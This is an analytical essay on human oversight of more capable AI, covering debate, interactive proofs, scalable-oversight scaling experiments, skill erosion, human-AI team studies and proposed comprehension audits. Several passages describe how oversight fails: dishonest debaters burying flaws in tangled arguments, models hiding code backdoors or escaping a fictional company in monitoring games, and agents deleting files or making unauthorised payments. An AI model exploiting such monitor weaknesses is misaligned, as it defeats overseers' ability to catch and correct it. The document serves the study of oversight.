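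Some software offers similar conditions. The developers of seL4, a secure core for an operating system, proved that their program met its specification, but Langley notes that they wrote more than twenty times as many lines of proof as of code. AI could now do most of that work, which leaves people to write the specification, and that is harder than it sounds. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will meet it, and a proof checker will certify that program. Someone has to think of adding the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

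A sorting program needs two such conditions. Nobody knows how to write down all the conditions that a good plan to treat a patient or reorganise a school must meet, so a machine has no formal statement to check, and people have to judge the plan itself.

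## Whether a judge who understands less can still catch errors

When no machine can check a plan or an argument, the case for relying on checking depends on whether people can judge the work more easily than they could have produced it. Computer scientists have identified some conditions under which a weak judge can reliably check a much stronger party. Researchers have also tested judges who know less or are less capable than the systems they judge.

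### Answers that are quick to check

Suppose someone has to set 300 switches so that they satisfy 1,000 rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But if somebody proposes a setting, anyone can check it in an hour or so by going through the rules one at a time.

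This puzzle, called 3-SAT, is in NP, which is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a correct answer. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make finding an answer to them much harder than checking one.

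In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ however small c is.

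So finding a solution to 3-SAT is easier than most experts had believed, but this doesn't make it quick. For example, 2 to the power n/10 and 2 to the power √n are both about 1,000 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 they are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰. The second is far smaller but still more than 10³⁰, and 2 to the power √n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. A method can therefore disprove the hypothesis and still be much slower than polynomial time, and whether P equals NP remains open.

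The refutation also makes no practical difference to solving puzzles. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated that the new method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which is more than any computer could store.

The people who judged this result were about as well qualified as anyone could be. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and verify it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before the release. Lean had confirmed the proof, and Szeider found that its formal statement correctly expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's.

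### Work that is easier to produce than to check

NP is a poor guide to work in general, because it includes only problems whose answers are quick to check. Other tasks are easy to do but hard to check. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program will stop. Until November 20, for example, nobody knew for certain whether a program that looked for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and stopped when it found one, would run forever.

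A supervisor who asks for a program that stops, and gets one they can't understand, can reject it and ask for a simpler one. People delegate a lot of work on these terms. For example, a client can reject a report because its reasoning is unclear, without showing that any of it is wrong.

Rejecting unclear work protects a judge only when they know they are confused. An honest programmer may leave a mistake anywhere, but a dishonest one will put it where the reviewer is least likely to look. The reviewer has to examine all the code, because a dishonest programmer can hide a flaw in any part that goes unchecked.

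A judge can catch a flaw more easily if a critic finds it and points it out. It can take an expert weeks to find a security hole in a program, but anyone can watch the expert use it to break in. The judge then needs much less skill than the critic, provided there is a critic who can find the flaw and is willing to reveal it.

### Questions put to a stronger party

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. Randomness greatly helps the verifier because it keeps the prover from predicting the questions and preparing for them.

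Suppose a system is given two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a third table, C, as their product. Repeating the multiplication by the school method takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test. The verifier picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, works out A(Br) and Cr, and compares them, which takes about three million steps. The two results always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C has any error, so a wrong table passes five such tests with a probability of at most 1/2⁵, or about 3%. The verifier doesn't need to know how the system did the multiplication.

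Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the verifier be a person who sometimes does. In one example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of revealing the conflict. The organiser would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 100 requirements would be easier. If the schedule broke 20 requirements, 14 random checks would be enough. Random checks are therefore most useful when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks. This is true of Freivalds's test, where even one wrong number in C makes at least half of all the possible lists fail.

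When people make mistakes, extra checks also raise the chance of rejecting a true claim. Suppose the system gives an adequate answer 99% of the time, the person carries out 98% of checks correctly, and a single failed check is enough to reject the claim. If the slips are independent, a true claim will survive five checks about 86% of the time, but 14 checks only about 65%. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a series of small checks still beats one big one, mainly that each small check must be easy enough to offset the larger number of them. They tested the approach only with language models in both roles, so they did not measure how reliably people would do the checking.

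### Debate and tangled arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems could help a weak judge by debating each other. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers, and the judge decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

In principle, a debate can reduce a long argument to one small question. Suppose a system's argument has 1,000 steps and its opponent thinks one of them is false. The opponent says which tenth of the argument contains the mistake, then which tenth of that, and then which of the remaining ten steps it is, so the judge checks only that step. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any question in the class called PSPACE, which includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

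The worst flaw in a real argument is sometimes in a single step, as it was in Masullo's 940-page attempt at the Riemann hypothesis.

A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by making an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose the 1,000 steps lead to a false conclusion, but even the system that wrote them can't tell which step is wrong. Its honest opponent may have separate evidence that the conclusion is false, but if it has to attack one step and picks at random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed one. The judge could rule against any argument whose opponent strongly objects to the conclusion, but then long arguments that are correct would lose too. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

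Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed a partial remedy in 2025. Roughly, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to name a false one. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is only 37%. The opponent can then doubt the whole argument without finding a suspicious step. The guarantee holds only for some arguments, because the honest side needs a case that still works when these estimates are slightly off.

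Human judges also struggle when an argument is broken into pieces. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Work that people can judge only by thinking about it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three categories by what people can use to evaluate it. He is mainly interested in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, but the categories apply more widely.

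| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether an agreed measure improves | Reducing a model's error in predicting text |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Biology, physics, much alignment research |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Philosophy, futurism, an overall case that an AI system is safe |

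Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two rows, because people have a good record of telling good science from bad. Their record with conceptual research is much weaker. Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries, and alignment researchers disagree about which work in their own field is good.

This is a particular problem for the depth argument. If deep understanding helps a judge anywhere, it should help most in conceptual research, where the judge has little else to rely on. But when experts with deep knowledge of a subject can't agree about one another's work, some of them may still have good judgment, but a supervisor has no easy way to tell which of them to trust to judge an AI's work.

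Carlsmith also doubts that debate can always close a large gap in understanding. He imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers who probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the task were split into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points. Professional physicists might be just as unable to evaluate an AI's string theory if it were far beyond them.

Besides examining the work itself, a judge can consider who produced it and how. People do this when they trust a textbook because of its authors and reviewers. Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the judge has to rely more on the work itself.

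### When good work is rare

Even an accurate judge can approve mostly bad work when few of the proposals are good. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. If 100 of every 1,000 proposals are good, the judge passes 95 good ones and 45 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted proposals are bad. If only 10 of every 1,000 are good, the judge passes an average of 9.5 good ones and 49.5 bad ones, so about 84% of the accepted proposals are bad.

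If g is the share of proposals that are good, and the judge passes a share p of the good ones and b of the bad ones, the share of accepted proposals that are bad is

(1 − g)b / (gp + (1 − g)b)

When g is small, the quality of the accepted work depends almost entirely on b. If only 1% of proposals are good, this judge could accept no more than about one in every 2,000 bad proposals and still have 95% of the accepted work be good. Proof checkers do better than that, but few human reviewers of plans or essays could come close to that rate.

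A second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. Requiring approval from two judges with the same pass rates would reduce the share of approved proposals that are bad from 84% to about 22% if their errors are independent, but would leave it at 84% if they make exactly the same mistakes. The 5% pass rate for bad proposals can also rise, since a system that learns which ones get through can produce more of them.

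### A weak judge with a strong critic

Early debate experiments often gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Some of the benefit probably came from the evidence the debaters quoted. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

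*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what makes debate help a weaker judge when no information is hidden from the judge. The study used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles in a version of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic, played by the same strong model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic.

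Some of the judges were much weaker than the debaters. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged.

The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right answers and how well they identify wrong ones. This stops a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 70 out of 100 answers are right, such a judge will be correct 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 41%.

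Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs where the score rose, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Reviews of the transcripts showed that when judges in the successful pairs reached correct verdicts, they had usually worked through the problem themselves. The two other judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

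The successful judges' scores were within three points of their critics' scores. This supports the idea that a weak judge can use a strong critic's help, since Gemini 3 Flash could evidently confirm objections to answers on puzzles it usually couldn't solve. But it also means that the critic largely determined how well the judge did. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of bad answers, which gave the judge no specific objection to check.

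The same experiments offer some direct evidence that checking is easier than producing. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems told right answers from wrong ones 76% to 91% of the time. Judging is easier partly because there are only two possible verdicts, but a model that approved all of its own answers would be correct only as often as it solved the problems, so the higher figures reflect real checking.

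Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases, so one good critique may be enough. The researchers caution that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and that their tasks all had answers a computer could verify. The critics were also free to say what they thought, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a critic wanted a wrong answer to pass.

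### People who read debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people as well as AI models. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Every participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

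Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 right answers out of 92 to 53. In the comparison group, participants could question a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and half the time that statement was false. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, but they became more confident.

The improvement was statistically significant, but with 92 people, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so it might be no better than chance. The group also scored unusually low at the start. If people are guessing, a group that happens to do badly the first time will tend to do better the second time, with or without a debate. Other results also suggest that debate helps, though. People who read a debate before discussing it in groups improved from 52% to 63%, although this was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests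 they had run.

A supervisor could make better use of such judges by taking their confidence into account. Of the verdicts in which people were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but these made up just over a quarter of the total. When small groups voted after a debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more, 65% of their verdicts were right.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, they changed as follows:

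| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2's gain and the loss by Gemma, a small Google model, were statistically significant. The other two changes could have been chance.

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of model judges and told some members to start from a false belief. When all three members were copies of the same model, a lone member with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 19% and 26%. The reversal was not statistically significant for panels of three, but it was for panels of seven. This fits the arithmetic showing that a second judge is much less useful if they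 share the first one's mistakes.

### Whether the difference supports the depth argument

Carro and colleagues' experiment compared how much judges improved, and people had more room to improve. GPT-5.2 was right more often before reading anything than people were afterwards. The result therefore doesn't show that people have a deeper understanding that lets them recognise a good argument when weaker models can't, though the paper's title could suggest this. The researchers' explanation is that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Unlike the people, the models probably knew most of the facts already.

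A closer comparison is with model judges that the researchers told to start from a particular belief, which was false for half of them. The five commercial models finished between 51% and 61%, about level with people. Three small open models did worse on average, losing 8 to 11 points after the debate, depending on how the researchers had instilled the belief. But the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so it may have been unclear to some whether to play a part or answer honestly. People had no clear advantage over the stronger models in this comparison.

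In addition, the participants were members of the public judging unfamiliar topics, while the depth argument is about experts who understand a subject deeply but get fewer answers right than an AI. A direct test would choose experts and models that solve similar numbers of problems in a field, then give them the same work to review, with planted errors. If the experts caught more of the errors and could explain why they were errors, that would be evidence that they understand the field more deeply. Neither of the 2026 experiments ran this test.

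They do support a limited version of the checking argument. A judge can sometimes benefit from an argument they could not have come up with, as long as someone else makes it and the judge can test it.

### A widening gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to prevent it.

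The researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. These ratings measure skill at one role in one game, so a generally weaker model can still have the advantage if the game favours the Guard.

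The effect of general ability differed between games. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from greater ability than Guards did, because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference, presumably because they were evenly matched. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that a stronger system doesn't automatically win if an equally strong one argues against it.

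Engels and colleagues also considered a chain, in which people trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one big jump, but they all have to succeed. Suppose the system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and the rules give the Guard a 300-point advantage. In a single step, the Guard is 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With two equal steps, each Guard is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With four, each Guard succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

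They estimated success rates for a general gap of 400 points, at which people comparing two chatbots' answers would prefer the stronger one's about ten times out of eleven:

| Game | Estimated success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates are also projections from single games. The researchers fitted lines to the ratings and assumed that the lines would continue and that each step in a chain would be independent of the last. No people took part, and the researchers say that the backdoors would often have been obvious to a human reader. We therefore can't learn much from the exact percentages about people supervising an AI at work. The more useful finding is that the same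 gap in ability matters more in some tasks than in others, so a supervisor's chances depend partly on how the task is set up.

### Raising the judge

If judges who understand more catch more errors, another approach is to teach people what the system knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

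They first searched the network for activation patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero favoured from those it had considered and rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves and contained information missing from a collection of human games. For each remaining concept, they found chess positions in which it mattered a great deal.

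Four grandmasters took part, all rated between 2600 and 2800, among the best players in the world. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
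| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages are based on tests of 12 puzzles each for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where the opponent would be tempted to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around the opponent's king, so the detour helps even though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster understood the detour after studying the calculations.

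The study had only four players, and all of them received the lessons, so without a control group we can't tell how much they would have improved from practice alone. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The study counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a player could score better by learning AlphaZero's style without understanding the reasons for it. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test and then chose another, so the scores may miss some of what they learned.

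Chess is a discouraging case for the depth argument. Grandmasters understand the game about as deeply as people ever have, but AlphaZero's choices reflected ideas that these four grandmasters had mostly missed. The lessons suggest that people could learn some of those ideas, although the researchers chose concepts because they seemed teachable. Even after the lessons, the players agreed with AlphaZero less than half the time.

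Lessons like these should reduce a supervisor's false alarms, because someone who doesn't know AlphaZero's ideas will take some of its best moves for blunders. The study did not test whether the lessons also help people notice real mistakes. The grandmasters could trust AlphaZero because years of games had shown how strong it was. A supervisor who learns from a system with no such record might also learn its errors, and would then be less likely to catch them.

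## What happens to human judgment when people oversee AI at work

Supervisors at work review the same kind of output day after day, usually alongside other duties, and may not learn for months whether a decision was right. Their understanding of the subject, even if better than the AI's, prevents harm only if they also look at the faulty output, notice the error in time, and have the power to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they can both recognise that action is needed and carry it out.

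Weakness at one step of oversight limits what the others can achieve. Suppose a supervisor would recognise 80% of errors on sight, reads 25% of the output, and can act in time on 90% of the errors they find. They would prevent 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 18%, of the errors. Perfect understanding would raise this only to 22.5%, while reading half the output just as carefully would double it to 36%.

### Understanding that fades or never forms

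In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how factory designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the process and take over when something went wrong. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have only a beginner's skill when the plant needs unusually skilled handling. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

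Bainbridge also thought that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by trying things and seeing the results. The automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and their successors would lack that practice.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested something close to the successors' problem by asking 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

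The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which implies about 65% for the others.) The gap was largest in debugging, or finding and explaining faults in code, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

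Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 68% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 65% |
| Write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Answer a few questions at first, then write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

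The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. But people chose their own approach, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

Other experiments have found that AI help can either lower or raise people's later unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gains were concentrated among people who used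 the assistant to explain concepts.

Delegating work also leaves people less familiar with the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48% of those who used it. Students who couldn't recall a line may not have read the code closely, though they could still have understood the program.

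*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short trials like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill. They are better evidence that people learn less when they hand work over to AI than that experts who start using it forget what they know. Bainbridge's argument about experts is plausible, but testing it would take years.

A profession can also lose understanding by training fewer people. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year. Park mainly blames budget cuts, but also the tempting inference that if machines can do mathematics, nobody needs to pay people to do it.

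### Why people stop looking

Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue.

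There is an economic problem as well. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that it costs more to keep people vigilant as an AI's errors become rarer. A simple case shows why. An employer can't see whether a reviewer really checked an answer, so it pays a bonus, b, whenever the final answer is right. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a reviewer who never checks still gets the bonus with probability 1 − p. Careful checking raises this to 1 but costs the reviewer c in time and effort, so it is worthwhile only if

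b ≥ c/p

If checking costs $1, the bonus for a correct answer has to be at least $10 when the AI is wrong one time in 10, and at least $1,000 when it is wrong one time in 1,000. The employer would have to pay that $1,000 for every correct answer, including the 999 that needed no correction. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational employer may accept occasional failures instead, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

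Many reviewers check carefully without a bonus because they take pride in their work or fear the consequences of a mistake, though Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough. An employer could also plant errors and reward people for catching them. If one answer in 20 contained a planted error, a $20 reward for each catch would, on average, cover a $1 cost of checking each answer. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it, but reviewers who know about the planted errors don't have to blame the AI for them. A more serious limitation is that employers can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of.

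### People, AI and the two together

Someone who checks an AI's answer can still miss an error, especially if they see the answer before forming their own. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts about 55% of the time, even though they had the information to catch the error.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result with AI answers. In its experiment, people received 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could have been chance, and people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

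Most studies of human–AI teams compare overall scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

When people outperformed the AI, the human-AI team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered its score by 0.54. For example, in one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the team 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

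*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly used older systems that sorted things into categories. But the pattern has continued with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update to the 2024 analysis, found that teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone.

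In experiments where the AI outperformed people, involving people made the results worse on average, which counts against the depth argument. Many participants were not experts, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant.

In medical trials, how well doctors using AI appear to perform depends on whether they are compared with doctors working without it or with the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a more recent simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI help raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis from 65% to 75%. That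 is a clear benefit to patients, but it doesn't show that doctors with AI outperform the AI alone, which is a harder test.

Some human-AI teams do outperform the AI alone, as people working with GPT-4o did in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They also did better with the AI than alone on questions it could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a stronger one would leave people less room to contribute.

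A team's overall score can also understate how much a good supervisor helps. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules four correct answers. The team gets 94 right, one fewer than the AI alone. If each AI mistake is a missed cancer and each wrong correction leads only to an extra scan, the reviewer has still done a lot of good. To judge oversight, researchers need to report how many of the AI's mistakes people caught and what harm the wrong corrections caused.

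The studies may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten included feedback on whether participants' answers were right. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human-AI teams outperformed the better of the two working alone by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone by 0.31. These results suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out how far to trust it, but no study had varied the feedback, and the positive estimate could be due to chance.

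### Too much to read, too late to stop

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

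Bodkin and colleagues studied more than 2,000 public code repositories run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their 2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. For accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the review rate fell below 30%.

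Reviewers may be working as hard as ever. If the amount of code grows to 2.83 times its earlier level and comments per line fall to 46% of theirs, total comments rise by about 30%. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer faults, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive. Still, experts could understand most of this code if they had time to read it, so their depth of understanding is not what limits them.

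Timing matters more when people oversee agents, because agents act as well as write. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that silently delete files or make unauthorised payments. A supervisor who reads the record an hour later may understand what went wrong but be unable to undo it. Even someone watching live may need time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Some failures take only seconds. For these, Bainbridge advised automating the response or, if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, not building the plant.

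Finally, the supervisor needs what *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) calls causal power, the ability to change what the system does. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and the World Economic Forum notes that regulators won't accept a token human review. The reviewer must have the knowledge to assess the decision as well as the authority to overrule it, and a law can grant only the authority.

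### Examining the people

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do AI research. The audits would apply Klowden and Tao's test of an author to the people who approve an AI's work.

An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or engineering, such as a new training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. Between them, they would have to explain each important part of the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They would also need to be familiar with the results, but they would not have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that fully.

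The group could pass, pass on condition that it fix certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work, including for internal use, until the people responsible showed they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not be punished, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

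Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Seventeen random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of projects would fail, but only a 58% chance if 5% would. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a single badly understood project.

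Nobody has tried the scheme at a leading AI company. Auditors might depend on the company for income, and companies racing each other would be tempted to weaken the standard. Even a well-run audit would test mainly whether people understand the work and, to a lesser extent, whether they looked at it, so an engineer could explain a design perfectly and still have missed a sign error.

### Checking less, in the right places

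Much of this evidence counts against asking people to check everything, but there are other ways to organise oversight. Wharton recommends having people decide when to trust the AI, and choosing systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

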